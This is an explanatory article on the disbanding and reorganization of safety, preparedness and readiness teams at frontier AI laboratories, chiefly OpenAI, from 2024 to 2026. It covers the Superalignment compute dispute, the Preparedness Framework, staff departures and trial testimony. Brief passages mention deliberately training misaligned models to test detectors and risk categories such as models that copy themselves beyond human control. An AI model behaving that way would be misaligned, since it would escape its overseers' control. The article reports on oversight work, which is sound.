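# Disbanding and reorganization of safety and readiness teams at frontier AI laboratories since 2024

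## What safety and readiness teams do, and where they stood by September 2024

Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They employ people to study the harm their own models might do, and since 2024 they have repeatedly closed, divided or moved those people's teams. Much of the public record concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which set up two such teams in 2023 and had broken up one of them by the summer of 2024.

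How much disbanding or reorganizing a team matters depends on what the team was doing. That is hard to tell because companies and reporters use the word "safety" for at least three different jobs.

### Three jobs under one name

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than those people. Much of it is exploratory, with uncertain results and a timeline that extends beyond the next model release. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gives the usual argument for it. At the time, laboratories relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. Once a model is much more capable than the raters, they can no longer reliably tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good. OpenAI's researchers proposed to build an AI system roughly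 as good at alignment research as a human, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. They would need AI systems that help people evaluate other AI systems, and automated searches for bad behavior and for problems in a model's internal workings. They also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to check whether their tests would detect them.

None of this work had a launch date, but it did have practical by-products. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *Exodus at OpenAI* that some of the best methods for stopping today's language models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from researchers whose real concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI, roughly, as autonomous systems able to do most of the economically valuable work that people do.

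Release assessment is the separate job of testing a model for dangerous abilities and judging whether its safeguards are adequate before the company releases it. Testers might check whether a model can break into well-defended software, or whether it could help someone with one undergraduate biology course make a weapon. They work to a launch date set by someone else, and their verdict can cost the company money. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* does work of this kind, stress-testing models to find the full extent of their abilities, particularly in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems.

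Readiness teams advise on whether the company and the wider world are prepared to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely. They produce papers and recommendations, and companies ordinarily don't wait for these before releasing a model. OpenAI had an AGI Readiness team until October 2024, when the company dissolved it. The closest equivalent at Anthropic is probably the Societal Impacts team, which measures how the company's model, Claude, affects the way people think, work and relate to one another.

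The three jobs overlap. Anthropic's Alignment team, for example, studies the risks of future models and also works on the current Claude's persona. Distinguishing the jobs is still useful, because a company can truthfully say it has more safety staff than ever even if one of the three jobs has no one doing it.

### Separate groups, embedding and the reporting line

A laboratory can put its safety staff in a separate group or embed them in the teams that build the models. Several AI safety experts told The Information in 2024 that separating OpenAI's alignment researchers from other staff might have been a mistake all along, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Embedded staff also hear about a new model while it is still easy to change. A central group can end up filing warnings without acting on them, a weakness that The Next Web noted in *OpenAI split up the team that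 assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Critics of embedding reply that a safety team inside a research department has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* gives both positions.

Much of the disagreement is about the reporting line, the chain of managers who set a team's priorities, budget and promotions. Suppose a tester finds, a week before launch, that a model gives real help with cyberattacks. If the tester's manager is also responsible for the launch, that manager has to weigh the finding against the deadline, and the tester knows the same person will write their next performance review. Where people sit is a separate choice, so a tester could work among the engineers every day and still report to someone with no stake in the launch date.

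The worry also differs by job. In release assessment, it is about independence. Exploratory research can fail less visibly, because managers can starve it of computing power by favoring the next model quarter after quarter, without ever overruling a finding.

Reorganizations of these groups have taken four forms, sometimes in combination:

- The leader leaves and the company disperses the staff. OpenAI did this in May 2024 with its Superalignment team, which worked on the long-range alignment problem.
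- The team gets a new reporting line. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to a vice president of research and safety, as The Next Web reported.
- The company splits the work by subject. OpenAI had separate owners for biological and cyber risk by August 2026, according to The Next Web, though it denies that it disbanded the team that had covered both.
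- The mandate changes. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, has moved away from a long-term program of explaining them fully and toward work likely to help safety at once or within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained.

A change of mandate is the hardest of these to notice from outside, because the staff and organization chart can stay the same. It can also happen without commercial pressure. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehavior in models already in use and a concern that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

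### Superalignment and the 20% promise

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, within four years, and warned that failure could lead to human extinction. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years. Compute means computing power, in practice mostly access to specialized chips.

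OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute was ambiguous. In autumn 2023, in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit, the company said the 20% referred to compute it had secured by June 2023. This fixed the total but left the schedule vague. It also meant the pledge would become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company acquired more chips. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said nobody ever explained how the 20% would be calculated. The team could expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI had also pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and although the new team was its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, it expected other teams to contribute. Compute used elsewhere in the company might therefore, in principle,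 have counted.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. It drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

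Those sources also said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence at OpenAI to argue successfully for chips. In November 2023 he voted with other directors to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said that the trouble over compute grew worse from then on. Another disputed this and said that it had plagued the team from the beginning. If that is right, OpenAI was giving the team too little compute even while Sutskever was there to argue for it, and the shortage can't be explained only by his loss of influence after the boardroom fight.

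A figure for the shortfall appeared only in 2026, in a *New Yorker* investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) is a podcast discussion of that investigation. According to a summary by Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. On the most generous reading of the promise, that would not quite be a breach, since most of the computing power could still have come in the fourth year, but OpenAI closed the team within the first year.

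The evidence comes almost entirely from one side. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticized the company. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that the company had never enforced it, and that it was changing the paperwork. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The anonymous accounts carry more weight because they agree with what Leike wrote under his own name.

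Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of the announcement that Sutskever was leaving. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them within the company. On May 17, Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point (Fortune, 2024). He wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Leike was the person best placed to know what his team had asked for and received, though he was less well placed to know why others had refused its requests.

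Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to rise to match the stakes of each new model. They called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". Kahn read this as a shift from theoretical work on making later, more powerful models safe to testing models then in development. If that is right, their promise of better release assessment did not address the complaint about exploratory research.

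Before the end of May, OpenAI also created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board on safety. The Information observed that the committee's first members, Altman and three other directors, made up half of the eight-member board.

### The Preparedness team

OpenAI's other new group of 2023, the Preparedness team, mainly assessed models for release. OpenAI announced it that October, under the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry, to track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from the company's most advanced models. The first four risk areas were persuasion tailored to individuals; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and models that copy themselves and adapt without human control.

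Mądry (2023), in the December talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, placed the Preparedness team between two others on a spectrum. Safety Systems, at one end, tried to stop bad people from exploiting OpenAI's own products. Superalignment, at the other, was concerned with bad AIs doing bad things to people. Preparedness dealt with bad people doing bad things with AI. Its work did not fit the scheme neatly, since it also covered models that copy themselves, which is surely a case of bad AI.

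Mądry also gave the original Preparedness team part of the readiness job. Beyond testing, it was to forecast how risks would change and work out the procedures and partnerships by which "both the company and the world" could prepare. In a written statement to a US Senate forum the same week, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), he said he wanted to move discussion of catastrophic risk beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements and data-driven predictions.

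OpenAI published the procedure on December 18 in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of its rules for measuring severe risks and for the safeguards that each level of risk requires. The team was to grade models as low, medium, high or critical in each category, once without safeguards and once with them. The tests without safeguards would include versions specially trained for misuse, to show the worst case. The team would test before, during and after training, including whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model would score high if it could find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.

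Under OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness team would send a monthly report to a Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. The advisory group, which according to Mądry would include people from product and research as well as from the safety teams, would review the evidence and recommend what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose, would then decide, and the board could reverse the decision. Leadership appointed the advisory group's members and chair and could act without consulting the group, which OpenAI said had no power to "filibuster". The people who ran the tests therefore had a regular written channel to the board but no veto, so their influence depended on whether those above them were willing to listen.

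Mądry led the team for less than a year. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that in July 2024 OpenAI moved him to another role in its research organization. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team that month, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

### The count of August 2024

In late August Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. Those who had left included John Schulman, another of OpenAI's cofounders, and the researchers Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. Kokotajlo did not think they had acted together: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of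 AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say over what was fit to publish.

"Nearly half" is a fair summary of his numbers, but they are one man's estimate in round figures, and he had left four months earlier. He said he could not speak to the reasons behind every resignation. The count also leaves out people who worked on the safety of current models. Some former Superalignment staff had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects, so not all of the team's work was lost. In the reply that Goldman printed, OpenAI's spokesperson gave no other count and said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought the concern with AGI was overblown and would presumably not have minded a smaller team.

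At the end of September 2024, OpenAI still had its Preparedness team, under its second head, and its AGI Readiness team, which it disbanded less than a month later.

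## October 2024: OpenAI dissolves its AGI Readiness team

On October 23, 2024, Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI and that the company was disbanding the AGI Readiness team, which he led. He had joined the policy staff as a researcher more than six years earlier, later ran policy research, and was by then senior advisor for AGI readiness. He explained his reasons and plans over several thousand words in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, which covers the fate of the team in two sentences.

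### The team and where its parts went

Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company was ready to handle increasingly powerful AI. He also worked on the world's readiness to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI.

Brundage credited the two teams he had run, Policy Research and then AGI Readiness, with starting OpenAI's external red teaming program, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous behavior. He also credited them with driving the first several system cards, which report a model's risks and test results, and with publishing research on AI agents, regulation and the governance of computing power. He listed both teams' work together, so it is unclear how much of it AGI Readiness did under that name. AGI Readiness's latest project was a scheme of "levels of AI". Brundage thought the term AGI suggested a single threshold when there would be many steps,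 and he hoped to publish a paper on the scheme with OpenAI.

Two of his colleagues have since described the work in more detail. Steven Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020 to run product safety and then led part of the preparation for GPT-4's release. In a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, he said he had then moved to the governance team, where he and Rosie Campbell led work on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Later he studied AI agents and AGI readiness. Campbell told a court in 2026 that the readiness team worried particularly about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies control a disproportionate share of AI capability (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

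The economic research sub-team, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. OpenAI distributed everyone else among other teams. Brundage was also handing some projects to Josh Achiam, who was building a new Mission Alignment team. Brundage did not say how many people were moving, which teams they were joining or which projects would continue, and he named no one to take over advising the executives and the board.

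The company therefore kept much of the staff and at least some of the work, but it no longer had a group whose main job was to ask whether OpenAI was ready for AGI.

### Brundage's reasons

Brundage wanted to influence AI from outside the industry. He listed several considerations, said each had contributed to his decision to leave, and declined to rank them.

The first reason he gave was that his job left him no time for research he thought important, some of which would have more effect if he did it elsewhere. He named six subjects: measuring and forecasting AI progress, regulating the safety and security of frontier models, the economic effects of AI, speeding up beneficial uses of AI, governing computing power, and "AI grand strategy". Some of these were close to interests OpenAI had expressed, but he expected to take a different angle on them and to share his findings faster than a company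 could.

He also found it hard to publish on everything he cared about, because OpenAI had become so prominent and so many people reviewed its outputs from so many angles. He had not always agreed with the company's stance on review. He thought some constraints were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own policies, but he wrote that for him "the constraints have become too much."

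He also wanted to be less biased, and to have others see him that way. It is hard to judge an organization impartially while working with its people every day, and he thought outsiders were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He most wanted to tell governments that AI was improving very quickly and that they needed to act sooner, a warning people tend to dismiss as hype when it comes from an AI company.

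Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and the board a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. He thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside.

None of this mentions a launch date, a budget or a refusal of computing power, unlike Jan Leike's complaints when he left the Superalignment team in May.

### What the headlines added

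Most news reports led with the closure. CNBC's report, carried as NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*, mentioned it alongside the end of Superalignment. TechYes (2024), which reproduced an article from The Verge, described it as a sign of "mounting tensions" between OpenAI's original mission and its commercial side. The Decoder described the team as responsible for developing safeguards, which makes it sound like a group of engineers. It also reported that Brundage had serious concerns about the team's closure. He may have had them, but in his post he expressed concern about readiness in general, not about the closure.

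Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, also described the publishing limits more harshly than Brundage had. Meyer reported Brundage as saying that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on his published research. Brundage's own account was milder and blamed the company's prominence as much as its rules. Meyer had better support for the point that Brundage was not the first to have trouble. Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a director, for coauthoring a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo had complained of a "chilling effect" that August.

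Brundage gave two reasons why companies might cut corners on safety. A company bears only part of the harm its model might do, so it has less reason than society to prevent that harm. It also can't verify what its rivals are doing, so it assumes they will cut corners and feels pressed to do the same. He wrote that commercial incentives sometimes favor safety, but he did not think anyone should rely on them for risks that are new, diffuse, or improbable but very large. His argument is about product pressure, but he said explicitly that he was not commenting on OpenAI in particular.

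Brundage may have held back some criticism, since he thanked Altman, among others, for comments on earlier drafts, and few people would air their worst grievances in a text they had shown to their boss. In Obsolete's *End of an Era*, Garrison Lovely called him one of the last of an old guard of safety and governance staff. Lovely hypothesized that Brundage might stay polite even if he was unhappy, because a harsh farewell would discourage other safety-minded people from joining OpenAI, where their presence might matter a great deal if the leaders were still open to persuasion. He allowed that Brundage might really have had few complaints. Brundage did urge people to work there, because so many decisions about frontier AI depend on company staff and not on regulation. Lovely also quoted a commenter who argued that an adviser who has finished telling executives what to do has probably noticed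 that they aren't listening. But Brundage may simply have finished advising, and he had given a separate reason for taking his remaining work elsewhere.

Meyer offered a more ordinary explanation. Brundage's responsibilities had narrowed over the years from testing methods and current governance questions to handling a future superhuman AI. Meanwhile, OpenAI had hired senior policy people, including Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, to run work that overlapped with his. People in Silicon Valley call this "getting layered", and it happens to early employees of many fast-growing companies. Meyer guessed that losing the economists to Chatterji may have finally led Brundage to leave, but Brundage did not respond to his questions.

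### "Neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready"

Brundage asked how OpenAI and the world were doing, and answered that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world wasn't either. Nearly every report quoted that answer.

He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Being ready now is different from being on track to be ready when the time comes, and he gave no verdict on the latter. That would depend on how safety culture developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, how fast capabilities grew and how hard the safety problems turned out to be. He thought recent additions to OpenAI's board were steps in the right direction, but that the remaining gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

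The full statement is less of an accusation than it looked in the headlines, since a company can admit that it isn't ready for a technology it hasn't built yet. But if OpenAI's leaders agreed with him, it is odd that they closed the team whose job was to find the gaps. They may have had a good reason, such as wanting each product or research team to handle its own part of readiness, or thinking that the team made little sense without its founder. OpenAI gave no such explanation at the time.

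### OpenAI's reply, and the autumn of 2024

An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company fully supported Brundage's decision to pursue policy research outside industry and was "deeply grateful for his contributions". The spokesperson said that independent work would let him have an impact on a wider scale and that the company was excited to follow it. The statement, as NBC DFW printed it, did not mention the AGI Readiness team.

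OpenAI also offered his new venture funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not review his work before publication. Brundage appreciated this but had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. The offer counts somewhat against the idea that the company wanted to silence him, since it was willing to fund his research outside the company.

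In September, the month before the announcement, chief technology officer Mira Murati, research chief Bob McGrew and vice president of research Barret Zoph all announced on the same day that they were leaving. Early in October, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors at a valuation of $157 billion and obtained a $4 billion line of credit. It expected to lose about $5 billion that year on $3.7 billion of revenue. The board was also considering a plan to turn OpenAI, then controlled by a nonprofit, into a for-profit business.

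A company losing money at that rate has strong reasons to care about products. OpenAI is much less likely to have closed a policy team to save on salaries, since it had more than $10 billion available and was offering to support the team's leader elsewhere. Not every change that autumn weakened safety oversight. In September, the company had announced that the Safety and Security Committee, which Altman had sat on, would become an independent oversight committee of the board.

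Lovely thought OpenAI's planned restructuring might have influenced the timing of Brundage's exit. Brundage had worried about the for-profit arm when OpenAI created it in 2019, but later accepted it because he saw many safeguards for the mission. He did not list the restructuring among his reasons for leaving in 2024, so the link is conjecture.

### Ngo, Campbell and Adler

Three people who had worked with Brundage announced their own departures by the end of January 2025. They did not all give the same reason.

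Richard Ngo, a governance researcher who reported to Brundage, resigned three weeks after Brundage's announcement. Lilian Weng, the vice president of research and safety, had announced her resignation a week earlier. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reported that Ngo told colleagues that unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had made it harder to trust that his work would benefit the world in the long term. He did not specify the events, but the period began around the time the board fired Altman and then took him back. In a longer excerpt of the message printed by Data Center Dynamics, Ngo wrote that there was "no single main driver" of his decision. He wrote that OpenAI seemed well on track to make AGI, but that he and others had gradually found it much harder to contribute to making AGI "go well", especially to preventing existential risks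 to humanity. He did not say whether that difficulty came from the company's priorities or from the problem itself. He also wrote that he had really enjoyed his time there.

Campbell left shortly afterwards. She had joined in 2021 to help set up safety policies for customers who built on OpenAI's models, and later moved to policy research with Brundage. Of the three, she connected her exit most directly with the closure. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* noted that she mentioned both Brundage's departure and the end of the team in her farewell message. She told colleagues that she could not see a place to continue this kind of work at OpenAI, and that some of the past year's changes had unsettled her. She was also glad that the company had supported what she called a "slightly weird kind of policy research", on subjects such as digital sentience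 and the governance of AI agents. She asked those who stayed to remember that the mission was not simply to build AGI, and to consider that the current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

Brundage wrote that OpenAI was distributing the team's members among other teams, while Campbell could find nowhere at the company to do her job. Both were probably right, because OpenAI was offering people new posts but not a way to continue all of their work.

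Adler left OpenAI late in 2024, after four years, and announced his departure on January 27, 2025. Nolan (2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*) quoted him as "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble because, he said, no laboratory had solved alignment and racing faster made it less likely that anyone would solve it in time. He argued that even a laboratory that wanted to act responsibly would face rivals who cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to speed up. He criticized the whole industry and did not mention the readiness team.

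In the podcast interview, Adler described how such competition had affected decisions he saw from inside OpenAI. When another developer chose to allow some use of its model without a particular guardrail, that was "a meaningful consideration for us" in deciding whether OpenAI should allow it too, on the reasoning that one more company doing the same would add little harm. If every company reasons this way, each can loosen its rules in turn while believing that its own step made almost no difference. Adler also gave a more favorable reason for looser rules, which was that OpenAI had built better tools for detecting abuse and so could forbid less. His example concerns content policies for products already on sale, so it is only indirectly relevant to a team that wrote papers about AGI. Unlike the farewell messages, however, it gives a first-hand account of competition affecting a safety decision.

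In April 2025, Ngo, Campbell and Adler were among twelve former employees who asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). They argued that the nonprofit should stay in control. Another signer, Markov, said much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. The judge refused the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before the court.

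### Campbell's testimony in 2026

Campbell's views reached the court a year later, when Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in Oakland, California, on May 7, 2026. Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned the charitable mission in order to enrich insiders.

She testified that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined and that people commonly talked about AGI and safety, but that over time it became "more like a product-focused organization". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes this testimony and says she joined the readiness team in 2021, although by her own earlier account she began with safety policies for customers. She said that when the team closed, members could look for other jobs inside OpenAI, but she saw none with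 the work she wanted to do. She thought it would be difficult to achieve the mission without that work. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that about half of the team left the company. Nobody has published the team's size, so "half" could mean a handful of people.

Campbell's most specific example of a failure was Microsoft's release of a version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. The release was unrelated to the team's closure. Campbell did not think the model was a great danger, but she objected because she thought the company needed reliable habits before its technology became more powerful.

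OpenAI's lawyers argued during cross-examination that money and products served the mission. Campbell agreed that building AGI probably required significant funding and that commercial products required computing power, but said that this computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The Mendocino Voice and TechCrunch each report only part of this exchange. Her answers are consistent, despite seeming to conflict, if the mission is more than building AGI, as she had told her colleagues when she left. She also said that building a superintelligent system without the right safety measures would not fit the mission of the organization she had joined.

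Campbell also conceded to the lawyers, as a "speculative opinion", that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's. She also had to explain why she had signed the November 2023 staff letter asking for Altman's return. She said she had feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

Campbell's testimony is useful because she gave it under oath and faced hostile questions, but she was a witness for one side and had already taken a public position on OpenAI's structure. She also described a general drift in the company and did not report a decision to trade the team for a product. Early in the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the parties that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney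 in trial*. The advisory jury later sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The verdict rested on the statute of limitations, so the court did not decide whether Campbell was right about the company.

### Brundage's criticism of March 2025

Brundage became more outspoken after he left. In March 2025 OpenAI published a statement, "How we think about safety and alignment", that described progress toward AGI as continuous. It argued for "iterative deployment", which meant releasing systems, learning from how people use them and improving the safeguards. The company contrasted this with its handling of GPT-2, a language model that it had at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. It now described this as an example of "outsized caution", which came from expecting AGI to arrive in a sudden leap.

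Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported Brundage's reply. Brundage praised most of the statement but said that it rewrote the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way". He said OpenAI had released that model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which was "100% consistent" with the approach it was now presenting as new. He added that nobody had based the decision on the idea of a sudden leap, and that many security experts had thanked the company for its care.

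He was more worried about the burden of proof. If the company treated past caution as a mistake, anyone who wanted to delay a later model would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Without it, OpenAI would "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. He wrote that if he still worked there, he would be asking what the company hoped to achieve by "pooh-poohing caution in such a lopsided way".

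Brundage had been closely involved in the GPT-2 decision, so he was defending his own work. Many researchers had argued in 2019 that the fears were overblown or that OpenAI was seeking publicity, and later events partly supported them. But his objection doesn't depend on whether GPT-2 was dangerous, because a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary can still have been right given what the company knew. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative added that learning from releases works best when each model differs only slightly from the one before, and he doubted that this would hold for OpenAI. Trager had commented on a draft of Brundage's farewell post, so his view is not wholly independent. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

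Much of an internal readiness adviser's job is to ask such awkward questions before publication. By then Brundage could ask them only on X. The episode also fits his stated reason for leaving, which was to speak more freely. It offers little evidence of why the team closed, and he did not claim otherwise.

### How far this was product pressure

Nobody has produced evidence of product pressure in the sense of managers taking the team's people or computing power for a launch. The team needed little compute, and no release depended on its papers. Meyer reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI gave staff only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. That is much more direct evidence that a deadline limited safety work, but it concerns release assessment rather than this team.

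The case for gradual pressure is stronger. As a company grows around its products, it hires senior people for policy, economics and communications, and more of its staff have a reason to review what a researcher wants to publish. Brundage's complaint about review and the transfer of the economists to a new chief economist both fit this pattern, and Campbell's testimony describes it directly. Readiness work could have lost its place without any executive deciding against it. But the same facts also fit an ordinary reorganization after a team's founder leaves, which happens even in companies with no safety mission.

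The episode is therefore weak evidence that product pressure closed the team, and stronger evidence that OpenAI did not much mind losing it as it became a product company. An internal account of the decision could change that judgment, particularly if it showed whether Brundage's resignation prompted the closure or he already knew it was coming.

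## 2025: where OpenAI's readiness and testing work went

The AGI Readiness team's economists moved together to work under OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The company's work on catastrophic risk is harder to trace. The Preparedness team lost two leaders in less than a year, and OpenAI then spread the team's tasks among several groups.

### Economic research under the chief economist

The economists continued to publish. In September 2025 Chatterji, the researcher Tom Cunningham and several colleagues released *How People Use ChatGPT*, which drew on about 1.5 million conversations and found that more than 70% of ChatGPT's use was unrelated to work. In 2023 Pamela Mishkin, who led the economists before the transfer, and three coauthors had estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. Two papers can't establish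 a trend, but these show that a company's economists can study subjects ranging from how customers use the product to whose jobs it might change.

Cunningham left OpenAI the same month the ChatGPT paper came out. In December, Wired reported, citing four people close to the situation, that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. At least two members of the economic research team had quit, partly out of frustration with this hesitancy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* gave data on the jobs AI might replace as one example of such research. In an internal farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. He then joined METR, a nonprofit that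 tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the scope of the economic research team, as CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) relayed from Wired. Even if true, this doesn't settle the staff's complaint, which was about what the team could publish rather than what it studied. A team can take on new subjects while its managers grow more cautious about unwelcome results.

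A more innocent explanation is that OpenAI held back forecasts of job losses because they were weak. Such forecasts are uncertain, and a company whose every statement on the subject makes news might reasonably be strict about what it publishes. But this explanation works only if OpenAI was as strict with good news, and Wired's sources described a reluctance to publish bad news in particular. It would be much easier to judge between the two explanations with a draft that OpenAI declined to release and the reasons it gave the people who wrote it.

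Brundage had complained of publishing constraints a year earlier, and the economists' experience after the transfer suggests that he was right. It also shows that product pressure can exist without a launch deadline, since a paper on unemployment could embarrass a company that sells automation to employers and lobbies governments about how to regulate it.

### The Preparedness team's leaders

OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of his Preparedness job in July 2024, days before a group of US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company. His new role was in AI reasoning and included related safety work, according to Fortune (2025). A former senior employee told Obsolete that the change was particularly alarming because Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from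 Harvard in 2020, began managing the team's daily work.

Candela held the post for about eight months. In mid-April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare applications of AI. He had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to build things again. He expressed no complaint about safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said he had been closely involved in writing the next version of the Preparedness Framework and would probably stay involved in some capacity. As with Mądry, OpenAI made no public announcement when he left the post.

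OpenAI did not immediately replace him. The spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had restructured its safety organization and put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews test results and recommends how to respond. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for two months. The spokesperson said she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including deciding which safeguards a model needed. Several teams now shared the rest of the Preparedness work, such as measuring capabilities and building safeguards.

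OpenAI had someone in charge of the judgments, and testing continued. But outsiders could not easily tell who was responsible for what, and apparently neither could people inside the company. One former employee wrote to Obsolete that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed", and that it was never clear what the company had promised, whether it had kept its promises or who was doing the work. The board's Safety and Security Committee had also lost many of its original technical members. Of the five senior staff who joined it in May 2024, only the head of security, Matt Knight, and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were still in the same or similar jobs at OpenAI. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and board member, had become the committee's chair.

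OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness in December 2025, at a base salary of up to $555,000. The post had apparently been empty for about nine months. Altman's call for applicants mentioned the safety of running systems that can improve themselves. Fortune's report on the search called Mądry the previous head, although Candela had held the job after him, which suggests that the second change had drawn little attention.

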